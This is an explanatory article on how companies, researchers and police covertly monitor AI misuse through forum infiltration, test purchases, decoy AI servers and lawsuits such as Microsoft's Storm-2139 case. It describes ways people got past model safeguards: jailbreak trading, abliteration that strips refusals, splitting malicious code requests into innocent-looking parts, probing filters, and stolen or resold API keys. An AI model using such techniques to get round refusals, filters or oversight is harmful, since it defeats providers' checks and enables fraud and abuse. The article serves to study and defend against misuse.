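# Undercover monitoring and honeypots against AI misuse: methods, findings and legal limits

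## What covert monitoring of AI misuse is and who does it

Covert monitoring of AI misuse means secretly watching people who use artificial intelligence models in ways the models' makers forbid. Investigators read forums, invent identities, make test purchases and set up decoys, using techniques from older work against cybercrime, terrorism and the drug trade. A provider, meaning a company that offers an AI model to users directly or through a programming interface (API), can read much of what passes through its own systems. However, those systems do not show it misuse communities, which are the forums, chat channels and markets where people trade ways around its rules. The items traded include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, and stolen API keys, which are secret codes that let software use a provider's model and charge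 the use to the key's owner.

In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the threat intelligence company Open Measures said that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and advertise them on X.

Every method of watching people who misuse AI raises the questions of what it can show and when it becomes unlawful or wrong. The answers are very different for a student who reads an open Telegram channel and a detective who runs an illegal website.

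### What a provider's logs leave out

For each request, a provider can record the account, the input, the output, the time and the network address. Investigators can learn a lot from these records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts that were active in narrow time windows, each devoted to one technical task. In another cluster, the email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

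The same investigations showed the limits of the logs. OpenAI banned accounts that a Russian-speaking operator was apparently using to build malware. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and, OpenAI believes, assembled them elsewhere. The company concedes that it cannot independently verify anything that happened off its platform. The link to criminal groups came from evidence outside the logs, which the users had posted about their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups.

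Three kinds of activity are either missing from an AI company's logs or disguised in them: the use of open-weight models that people run privately, the use of access that intermediaries resell, and work done on other companies' models.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, outside the developer's view. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on the work of Tech Against Terrorism, notes that running such a model on private hardware removes the account, the log, the content filter and the provider who could withdraw access. A person who rents the same model from a hosting company may still leave records there. Some of these models no longer refuse anything. In a technique called abliteration, a developer finds the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals and removes it, with no further training.

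Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face, a public library of model files, and classed 11,598 of them as uncensored. Twenty-five of these had more than a million downloads each. These figures measure availability rather than crime. The most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that counts as uncensored because it has no moderation mechanism. The team also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums.

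In June 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that threat actors would be running their models locally within a year and that providers would no longer see what they were doing. That has come true only in part. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven fields of harm, from espionage to fraud, and all of them involved models that Anthropic controls. Many serious actors evidently still want those models. But a provider can publish only the misuse it caught, and one of the cases supports Schneier's prediction. According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one surveillance system also ran on local models, so the account ban did not affect it.

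Requests made through resold access appear in the provider's logs under the wrong name. Thieves collect API keys from public code, mobile apps and victims' networks, brokers sell them on, and resellers rotate through them until each one runs out. The network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 is a known case. Anthropic says stolen keys also give the thief "cover", because the activity appears to be the key owner's. One French-speaking hacktivist campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, with its traffic mixed into that of the owners. Other intermediaries, known as transfer stations, open thousands of accounts under false identities and pass their customers' requests through them. Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 such accounts and quickly moved to a second when Anthropic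 banned the first. In all these cases the provider can see the requests but not who made them, while someone who visits the reseller's shop may learn who is selling, at what price and to whom.

AI companies cannot see what their users do on other companies' models. The operators of a ring of fake dating apps used Anthropic's model, Claude, to play the invented partners, at roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. They used another company's model to suggest replies to the real people they had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image-editing model to make the profile pictures. Their instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the charges or the deception. OpenAI had the same problem when Chinese-language users asked ChatGPT about automating work with DeepSeek, a rival model, apparently for mass phishing. OpenAI could not confirm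 whether they went ahead, or with which model.

Companies narrow this gap by sharing their findings. Anthropic's public account of one influence operation let OpenAI connect the operation to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Without such exchanges, a provider has to extrapolate from its own cases. Anthropic can observe only its own models, but it wrote in August 2025 that its cases "likely reflect" patterns across all the most advanced models, which is a reasonable guess.

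### Breaking the rules and breaking the law

Misuse means using a model in a way that breaks the provider's terms of service. The usual penalty is losing the account, and only some misuse is also a crime. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, has recorded sovereign citizens (people who hold that their country's laws do not bind them) sharing prompts on X and Telegram, coordinating ways to get the answers they want from chatbots, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Sharing a subscription may well breach OpenAI's terms, but it is unlikely to warrant a police investigation.

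Other conduct is a crime regardless of the provider's terms. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) lists the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the access device fraud statute as laws a person may violate by entering a forum with stolen credentials. The same statutes plausibly apply to a stolen API key. Federal law also forbids possessing, distributing or intentionally accessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images where the law covers them.

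Many of the requests that worry providers could be innocent or could be one step in a fraud, such as requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website. OpenAI calls this the gray zone. Whether there is a crime depends on what the user intends and does with the answer, and the prompt may not reveal either.

A crime can also involve AI without being misuse in this sense. Someone who runs an abliterated model at home may not be bound by any provider's service rules, but he still commits a crime if he uses code it generates to break into a company.

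A sting is an operation in which investigators offer a person the chance to commit a crime and record the response, so it works only when the conduct is criminal. If an undercover officer offers a stranger a jailbreak and the stranger takes it, the officer has usually recorded a breach of a company's terms and nothing a prosecutor could use. Observation is useful even when no crime is involved, because a provider that wants to repair its model can learn as much from a law-abiding hobbyist as from a criminal.

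### Methods by rising intrusion

The methods run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Reading public posts: a researcher searches 4chan and open Telegram channels for jailbreaks aimed at a newly released model.
2. Joining under a false identity, or infiltration: an analyst invents a persona and gets into an invitation-only Discord server where members test jailbreaks together.
3. Buying what is on offer: with the provider's agreement, an investigator pays a Telegram seller for one of its stolen API keys, so that the provider can trace the theft.
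4. Running a decoy, or honeypot, which has no legitimate users: a security firm puts a server online that looks like an unprotected AI model and records what strangers ask of it.
5. Taking over a real service: police seize an uncensored image generator and keep it running for some weeks to identify its customers, as they have done with dark-web sites.
6. Proposing a crime: an undercover officer offers a jailbreak seller money to write malware against a named company.

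At the bottom of the scale, the investigator collects only what people have chosen to publish. At successively higher levels, the investigator deceives people, pays them, provides the place where they act, and finally suggests the crime itself. This order only roughly tracks intrusiveness. A decoy that logs an automated scan intrudes on hardly anyone, while an analyst who spends months winning a forum member's trust may learn more about that person's life than any purchase would reveal. A decoy can also be as small as a honeytoken, a fake credential such as an API key planted in public code, whose use shows that someone found or stole it.

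Official guidance in the United States and Britain focuses more on what an investigator does under a false identity than on the false identity itself. The Department of Justice sees "practically no risk" of federal criminal liability for a private investigator who reads and collects openly posted messages without replying, even under an invented name. That assessment doesn't extend to using a real person's name without consent. Asking general questions adds only a marginal risk, unless they look like requests for a crime. The risk grows when the investigator provides something in return, and closed forums may ask newcomers to prove themselves by delivering malware or stolen data. An investigator who gives members useful technical help, knowing what they plan, can be guilty of aiding and abetting. One who genuinely agrees that a crime should take place can be guilty of conspiracy even if nobody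 carries it out.

The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022) sets out a similar progression for British public authorities. Giving a false name on a registration form does not in itself create a relationship with anyone, and neither does a "like" or a "follow". An officer who uses a persona to ask to join a closed group run by a suspect will probably need a directed surveillance authorisation, which is formal permission for covert watching that is likely to yield private information. Once the officer has to interact further with the members, he or she needs authorisation as a covert human intelligence source, the UK legal term for an informant or undercover officer who uses a relationship to obtain information secretly. In the code's examples, a one-off purchase on an auction site with no private correspondence does not need this authorisation, but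 a series of purchases in which the buyer must engage with the sellers does.

More intrusive methods can also correct errors made by less intrusive ones, because much of what sellers advertise is false or outdated. Emma Stevens recalls in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that the early trade in jailbreaks was largely unverified and that the prompts often failed. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials. Anyone who had only read the advertisement would have counted it as resold Claude. A careful test purchase could have exposed the substitution, but it would also have given money to criminals.

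### Who does the watching

Only AI providers can link a prompt to an account. They can close the account without going to court, demand proof of identity and change the model. Some also investigate well beyond their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led staff to a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favorably. But providers cannot search a house, and handling customers' data gives them privacy duties that someone reading a public forum may not have.

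Security firms monitor misuse communities for paying clients. One such firm, ZeroFox, states in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) that its sources include "direct access to threat actors and groups through covert communication channels", and warns that it cannot always verify what it learns. These firms have a commercial interest in finding threats, so their evidence deserves scrutiny. They also have no police powers. The Department of Justice wrote its guidance largely for them, and advises them to adopt written rules of engagement, record what they do online, and expect that federal agents may at first be unable to tell them from the criminals.

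University researchers have no more legal power than the firms, but they usually publish enough of their method for others to test it. Lin and colleagues checked 84 randomly chosen models from those they had flagged, and all were uncensored. Charities and similar bodies tend to focus on one kind of harm. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. As *Guardrails Under Test* acknowledges, arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so court cases alone give an outdated picture of misuse.

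Police can search, arrest and, with the right permission, take part in conduct that would otherwise be criminal. They also have duties that private investigators do not. In the UK, the officer who authorises an undercover source must believe that the deployment is necessary and proportionate, and the public authority must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Criminal conduct requires a separate authorisation. A defendant may also raise entrapment, arguing that the state caused the crime it is prosecuting.

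The difference in powers is greatest with CSAM. Intentionally accessing it is a federal crime in the United States, so even a well-meaning researcher who enters a forum that trades in it to investigate may break the law. For this reason, the Department of Justice leaves such forums out of its guidance for private investigators.

A private person can also become part of a police operation. If a British force asks a researcher to befriend a seller of jailbreaks and report back, the researcher will probably need authorisation as a covert human intelligence source. The Home Office says an authority should also consider authorising someone who was not asked to help, if it knows that person is maintaining a relationship to gather evidence of crime and it intends to use that evidence in its own investigation.

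## How investigators enter and watch misuse communities

Most infiltrations begin on public pages. Even closed groups leave invitations, advertisements and usernames where strangers can find them, because they want new members and customers. Investigators follow these traces into the group, and both the risk and the deception increase as they go further. Sometimes outside pressure works better than stealth. In Microsoft's pursuit of the Storm-2139 network, one of the best-documented cases so far, members began volunteering information about one another once they learned that the company was suing them.

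### From the first search to the exit

Investigators find misuse communities largely by knowing their vocabulary. To study how criminals discuss uncensored models, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums (Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums) for 1,124 keywords taken from the models' names. Researchers at Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, started from advertisements. In 2026 they found more than half a dozen services that resold cheap access to AI models, all through forums and messaging platforms. They noticed that the Chinese-language offers seemed more numerous and much larger than the English ones, so a team that searches only in English probably sees the smaller part of this market.

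Investigators need only an account to join an open channel, but a closed one requires a persona, which is harder to maintain than to invent. The persona needs an interest that explains the visit, such as erotic fiction or cheap coding help, as well as a time zone, writing style and level of technical knowledge, and the investigator may have to keep all of these consistent for months. An account with some history arouses less suspicion than one opened the day before. A careful team also gives the persona its own computer, network connection, email address and, if it plans to buy anything, payment wallet, because a single shared detail can reveal the investigator's employer to members. Criminals make similar mistakes; Anthropic describes a French-speaking data thief who exposed a server's address and several of the codes that controlled the thief's Telegram bots.

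A group may admit anyone who clicks an invitation link, or it may require a recommendation from an existing member, an entry fee or a contribution. The contribution is the hardest requirement for an investigator to meet. Some criminal forums demand malware or stolen data, and the equivalent in a jailbreak group would be a working jailbreak or a live API key. An investigator who is not authorized to hand these over can offer something harmless, such as an explanation of a published research paper, or give up on the group. Shops are easier to enter, because a seller who interrogates customers will lose them. Okta's researchers reached one seller by messaging them on Telegram. Outsiders therefore tend to know more about sellers than about the groups that supply them.

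Once inside, the analyst saves each post with its time, username, channel and attachments, since users delete messages and administrators close channels without notice. Someone then has to classify each post by topic, which is slow and changes the results a great deal. Lin and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software built on uncensored models, and their search by model name returned 1,045 projects. Two security professionals spent seven days reading them and counted a project only when both agreed. (Their agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.) They found 229 projects that used an uncensored model, most of them harmless tools for private use. Only 14 offered services that the team classed as malicious, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. Counting every search result as malicious would have exaggerated the number about 75-fold.

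A test purchase can reveal whether the goods exist. Okta investigated sellers who offered accounts with an AI video company that gives new users a free trial. One asked for $40 in cryptocurrency for a newly created account, which he said was safer than a hacked one because the company was less likely to shut it down. He supplied a username and password and falsely promised that the account would become a paid membership when the trial ended. The seller had a history of cheating customers, and the criminal forum BreachForums had banned him. Okta does not say whether it paid the $40, which matters because buying such goods raises legal questions.

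Tests can also undermine an investigator's first guess. Ecomagent, another reseller, showed a sample reply on its website with a label typical of models that run on Google's cloud. This suggested that the service was using Google's free credits for new businesses. When Okta tested Ecomagent, none of the replies carried that label. The service may have changed its supplier, or the sample may never have been representative.

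To connect an alias with a person, investigators look for mistakes and reused details. The same username may appear on a forum and in a code repository, or two websites may share a server. Okta found that a reseller called Poison Claude had hidden its main site behind Cloudflare, whose network masks the location of a website's server, but had left a second address unprotected. That address led to a hosting company's servers in Mumbai. Anthropic traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to a French advertising agency, LKM Company. Somebody in France had registered the domains within ten weeks, and all the sites used the same hosting. Clues like these usually lead investigators to a server or a business before a person, and a server's location does not establish the operator's nationality.

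Investigators also have to plan how they leave. One who vanishes on the day of a police raid or a published report reveals to the members that they were the outsider. It is safer to let the persona lose interest gradually, or to leave it in place for later use. The team must also secure its evidence and decide whom to warn. Before publishing, Okta told Cloudflare and Anthropic what it had found. Cloudflare then put a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against the second address. The gap that revealed the Mumbai server has since closed and can no longer be used to track the service.

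### Storm-2139: a lawsuit as a source of intelligence

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. The keys opened the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models from Microsoft. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company says users typed a description of the picture they wanted into a program called de3u, which sent the request to a relay server. The server forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. De3u also told users when Microsoft's filters had rejected a request, which helped them learn what the filters would let through. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Slides about the case in the collection of NCSL, the National Conference of State Legislatures, also list children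 among the images' targets.

Microsoft's public account is more definite than its court filing about where the keys came from. In the blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft states that members of the network exploited credentials "scraped from public sources". In the complaint, it says that it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades stolen data.

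On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The claims ranged from computer fraud to racketeering, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. American courts allow a plaintiff to sue "John Does" and use the court's powers to identify them. Microsoft argued that the case belonged in Virginia because the organizations that run the .org and .net domains are based there, and because the images passed through an Amazon server in the state. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), and the defendants had lost the site by then.

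The seizure was the first way the lawsuit produced information. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services* reports that the seizure meant Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to a "sinkhole", a server of its own that receives connections meant for a criminal site. Any software that still tried to reach the old address would connect to Microsoft instead and reveal at least the network address it was connecting from, although that address might belong to a service that hides its customers' locations.

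Microsoft was already watching the channels the group used, and then saw members begin to guess who the John Does were and what might happen to them. On one message board, someone wrote that "Fiz", an alias that appears throughout the case, had accidentally revealed a real first name on two coding sites. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. The profile had no posts or followers, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

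Others wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. One email, which arrived on 11 January, the day after the filings became public, accused "drago" of using and selling Azure access. Another described a Discord server and a website that sold Azure keys, and claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft suspects that several of the senders belonged to the network and wanted to blame other members.

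An investigator who only reads has to wait for members to discuss something useful. Microsoft's lawsuit gave members an urgent reason to discuss who was behind each alias. Because the company had named nobody, every member could hope it was after someone else and had a motive to blame others. That motive also makes the tips unreliable, since a frightened member may exaggerate a rival's role. Nothing Microsoft has published confirms the figure of 3,500 users.

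On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed its amended complaint, which named four people. These are allegations in a civil suit.

| Person named | Alias | Apparent home | What Microsoft links to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran | The web page and code repository for de3u, and stolen Azure keys |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom | Relay sites and stolen credentials for Azure and several other companies' AI services |
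| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong | A version of the relay software for Google's cloud, and apparently stolen Google keys |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam | Relay sites and stolen credentials for Azure and several other companies' AI services |

Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for the names. Discovery is the legal process by which a party to a lawsuit can demand records from others, including companies that host websites or carry messages. Microsoft does not separate what it learned through discovery from what it read in the channels, so outsiders cannot tell how much the gossip contributed. Microsoft may have known some of the names before the members started guessing. However, The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports the company's view that the disruption let it investigate further.

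By then Microsoft had divided the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and sold access; and users. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Suspects in Lawsuit Against AI Hackers* reports that Microsoft had identified more than a dozen people. Two of them live in Illinois and Florida, and Microsoft withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft had used the lawsuit to gather intelligence, but it dropped its claims against the Illinois defendant, while keeping the right to sue again, because a civil suit and a prosecution over the same conduct can interfere with each other.

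The amended complaint also covers three newly discovered users, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft alleges that they gained unlawful access to its systems, but it found no sign that they had made images its rules forbid. This kind of investigation can identify users regardless of what they made, so someone who joined the network for cheap pictures of dragons would have appeared in the same records as someone making sexual images of a real actress.

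The publicity led members of the channels to post the names, personal information and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. One post offered pictures from the lawyers' work profiles and contact details taken from PDF documents. Lawyers who sign court filings cannot use a persona to conceal their identity as undercover analysts can.

There is only thin evidence for Microsoft's claim that the members' reaction proved "a powerful deterrent impact". The posts show that people were frightened and angry in January 2025, but Microsoft has published no figures on whether they stopped, or whether thefts of its customers' keys became rarer. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's timeline of its legal actions, lists the case under the name FizzDogg with no arrest or judgment. Entries for other cases include arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 over a phishing service and prison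 sentences in Egypt in February 2026 over another. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad, and any investigation that followed may still be secret. Meanwhile, other people have continued the trade in stolen and resold access.

### What the forums contain

Early counts of jailbreak communities are now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Anything Now* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 and found 131 "communities" among them, meaning clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. AI companies have since replaced the main models that the prompts targeted.

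Lin and colleagues searched the three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 16,106 listings. They filtered these with 145 terms related to language models, then examined the text and images of the remaining listings. This left 32, or about one in 500 of the original results.

The ratio doesn't show that criminals hardly use such models. The 16,106 listings were only matches for a set of names, and most had nothing to do with uncensored models. The search would also miss sellers who concealed which model they were using, as some do. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had relabeled its two open-weight models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", and the team identified them by reading its users' conversations on Discord. The study also wasn't meant to count jailbreaks or stolen keys.

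Of the 32 listings, twenty promoted finished applications. In the other twelve, experienced users taught newcomers how to build their own, and one shared a script for a private tool called DarkGPT along with a choice of four models to run it on. A single post like this can replace many sales, and people who follow it may never appear on a forum again.

Okta's work on resellers shows more clearly how such a business operates. Resellers commonly offer discounts of 70 to 90 percent off subscription prices. Poison Claude charged even less, at 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token (the small unit of text by which AI companies bill). Customers paid in cryptocurrency, received an API key, and changed a setting so that their coding software sent its requests to Poison Claude, which passed them on to Anthropic's models. The operators explained on their website that they kept the price low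 by buying cloud accounts that came with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, and spreading requests across them. Okta thinks those accounts were probably opened fraudulently.

The operators had also left part of their system open, so anyone who sent it a simple request could see that they had 881 customers, 872 of them marked "active". In *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an Okta director describes nearly 900 active users. That is a generous reading, because when 99 percent of accounts are active, the label probably means only that nobody has closed them. Ecomagent had also left part of its system open, and it reported fewer than 1,000 users. These leaked counts are still better evidence than advertised numbers.

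Kirk also examined seven gigabytes of stolen data that somebody released on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. Malware had copied the data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Okta found dozens of API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens, which keep a user logged in and let a thief skip both the password and the second security check. However, for Google, Microsoft and Amazon the team counted tokens that open a person's general account, so its totals include people who may never have used those companies' AI models. One collection that somebody chose to release is also a poor basis for estimating how many logins are on sale. Kirk mentions two victims, a software architect who received a bill for $25,000 and an organization that lost nearly $1 million before anyone noticed.

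Security firms such as ZeroFox have also followed talk in 2026 about jailbreaks for newly released models. Whether a jailbreak works is one of the few forum claims that an outsider can check directly, by running the prompt on the model. Until somebody does, a post is evidence only that its author says the jailbreak works. The tester has to be quick, because if the model's developer has already blocked the prompt, a failed test does not show that the seller was lying when he posted it.

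### What Anthropic learned from its own logs

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes how thieves stocked the kind of shops that Okta saw selling access. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for secrets that developers had left inside. Each secret that worked went straight to a Telegram group sorted into more than 100 types of source. A researcher who had infiltrated that group would have seen the stolen keys arrive, but probably not the ten rented servers used to find them or the break-ins that followed.

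The logs also show activity on a much larger scale. The two resellers that Okta examined had fewer than 1,000 customers each. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign that it attributes to Alibaba. The campaign aimed to copy Claude's reasoning into Alibaba's own models. Customer and exchange counts are not directly comparable, but these figures suggest that English-language forum shops probably do not account for most of the resold traffic.

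Anthropic sometimes learned who ran a reselling shop and why. Okta had pointed out that a reseller can read everything its customers type and may sell it. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such conversations from data vendors and trained models partly on them. Anthropic also found a reselling service that offered only its own and OpenAI's models, and concluded that a shell company belonging to MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, was running it to collect training data. A test purchase would have confirmed that the service worked without revealing that a rival laboratory owned it.

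Some sellers pass off a cheap model as Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, did the opposite by forwarding almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Few people would look for resold access to Claude in a service that claims to sell another model.

Investigators can learn more about the people involved from logs than from a forum persona. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

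A provider's records can also be incomplete and short-lived. According to Microsoft's complaint, the Azure OpenAI Service keeps prompts for up to thirty days, and staff may read only those that an automated system has flagged. Microsoft stores no prompts for approved customers who switch this monitoring off, so a thief who stole one of their keys would leave much less evidence.

Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting and data from other companies. In one case, it also needed outside help to identify the network. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group and had been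 watching the station.

Anthropic's evidence is also selective. The company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so they cannot be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and several of the organizations Anthropic accuses are its competitors. These limits don't make the findings false, but they make independent evidence from forums and test purchases valuable even where the provider has far more data.

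### Telling criminals from everyone else

Investigators often find people's intentions the hardest thing to judge. A hobbyist who enjoys outwitting a chatbot, a security researcher who tests its defenses and a fraudster who needs a phishing email may all ask for the same jailbreak in the same channel and in similar words. The twelve instructional listings that Lin and colleagues found do not show what their readers wanted to build.

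Some people belong to more than one group. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them, but also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims' official programs for reporting security flaws. This person's record with those programs would have looked like an honest researcher's. Mistaking a hobbyist for a threat actor is easier, and it is harder to correct because once an analyst puts the hobbyist's username on a list of threat actors, other firms may copy it, and the hobbyist will probably never find out.

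Forum monitoring also mostly detects people who talk about what they do. Lin and colleagues found 183 Discord accounts whose owners said they had paid for Muah.AI, a service with more than 14,000 active users, and treated the number as a minimum. Paying customers who keep quiet leave no such trace, nor do groups that admit only people they know personally. A rise in posts may mean that misuse is growing, that a news story has attracted curious visitors, or that a jailbreak has stopped working and users are complaining. To measure harm, an investigator also needs other evidence, such as a victim's bill, a provider's traffic figures or a working sample of the product.

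Security firms also have a commercial interest in the threats they report. Okta's articles on the resale market recommend Okta's own products against fake accounts and stolen sessions. That does not discredit the research, which includes screenshots, prices and a description of how the team obtained its figures. But small errors that make a threat look worse tend to go uncorrected. Okta's technical article reports more than 105,000 automated attempts to open accounts with the AI video company, from 251 network addresses, between June 2023 and July 2026. Kirk gives the same number of attempts and addresses for a single month of 2026. The most likely explanation is a misprinted year in the technical article, but the daily rate would be about 3,500 attempts over the single month and fewer than 100 over the longer period.

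## Decoy AI servers and planted credentials

Forum monitoring misses people who never post, but a decoy server, or honeypot, can record what some of them do. The operator puts a server online that appears to host an AI model left unprotected by mistake, and doesn't publicize it. Every visitor has therefore found it by searching, but many visitors are researchers or search engine crawlers.

Many decoys imitate Ollama, a free program that runs open-weight models on the user's own hardware and does not ask for a password by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites another team's count of 152,137 Ollama servers reachable from the internet at some point in a 362-day period. Decoys also commonly imitate LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several companies' models and therefore often holds valuable API keys.

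### How a decoy answers without a model

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates fourteen AI services but contains no AI. Visitors often begin by asking which models are installed, and the decoy returns a plausible list in the real service's format. If a visitor sends a prompt, the decoy picks one of 40 to 60 prewritten replies and varies a few details, such as the request number, so that repeated requests don't get identical text. If a visitor asks it to download a model, open a web address or start a program, the decoy logs the request and sends a suitable response, but does not carry the request out. Hammouchi and Lenzini call this "deception without inference", where inference means running a model to produce an answer.

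Fast replies can expose a decoy, because a real model needs seconds to write a reply that a script can send in milliseconds. Elzer and colleagues timed a real Ollama server and built similar delays into their own decoy, Ollure. Ollure takes two to three seconds to answer a prompt, almost a minute longer if the visitor switches to a model that is not in memory, and more than eight minutes to "download" a model with eight billion parameters. InferD's makers list its lack of such delays among the ways a visitor could recognize it as a decoy.

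The log should contain each request in full, with its time and the address it came from. Operators usually run a decoy inside a container, a package that keeps a program apart from the rest of the machine, and standard container settings replace every visitor's address with an internal one. No error message appears, so an operator could collect data for months before noticing that every request seems to come from the same place. Hammouchi and Lenzini avoid this by connecting the container directly to the host machine's network. Even a correct address identifies only the last computer the request passed through, which may be a rented server or an innocent person's hacked PC.

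The operator also has to stop visitors from using the decoy against other people. Some visitors submit a web address, hoping the server will contact a machine they choose. InferD blocks such contact with a firewall rule in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The rule lets the decoy reply to visitors but drops any new outbound connection it tries to open. Because the rule is separate from the decoy's code, it still works if that code has a bug.

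### Low, medium and high interaction

Security researchers grade decoys by how much a visitor can do with them. A low-interaction decoy gives fixed replies that don't depend on earlier requests, while a medium-interaction one has a few working functions. Ollure comes in both versions, and the medium one keeps track of which models a visitor has asked it to install, solves simple sums and repeats a word on request. A high-interaction decoy is a real system with weaknesses that an intruder can use to break in.

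The decoys in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, were evidently high-interaction, because intruders' programs ran on them. Wiz watched attackers install cryptocurrency miners and read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. On a low-interaction decoy, the same attackers would have sent a first command, received a canned reply and probably left. A high-interaction decoy reveals more of an attack, but its operator has to contain real malware.

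Canned replies also become less convincing over time. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, look like a server running a powerful model with its safety training removed. A script answered each request with the most suitable of 500 replies saved from a real model. The search service Shodan found the decoy within three hours, and over the next month it received more than 113,000 requests. By the third week, a scanning program that kept visiting had begun to ask simple abstract questions to find out whether a live model was answering.

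### What a real model adds and risks

A decoy that runs a real model can pass such a test, and it attracts people who rarely use decoys with canned replies. The security firm Permiso tried this in 2024, after thieves had used several clients' stolen Amazon keys to run AI models. None of the clients had recorded prompts, so nobody knew what the thieves wanted. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes how the firm left a working key to its own account on GitHub on 25 June 2024. The key gave access to Anthropic's models, and the firm logged all activity. Strangers tried the key within minutes. Visitors from twelve networks kept trying it for six weeks, and then one of them sent more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. This operator was apparently running a role-play service for customers. Almost all the conversations were sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse.

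A decoy that returned canned responses would probably have recorded none of this, because a reseller has no reason to connect customers to a key that doesn't work. But a real model answered those customers, and Permiso paid the bill, which Krebs on Security (2024) put at $3,500. Amazon complained that the researchers had "ignored fundamental security best practices" and had not acted on its warnings. Amazon cut off the account's access to the models about 35 hours after the surge began.

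Using a real model also did not show who was behind the service. Nearly all the requests came from one address in Moldova that hosted nothing public. Almost every character name that Permiso looked up also appeared on a public role-play site, but the site's operators replied that they run their own models on their own machines and are not involved in such attacks. The sample probably also overrepresents careless thieves, since Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs on Security that some resellers' software checks whether an account records prompts and avoids those that do.

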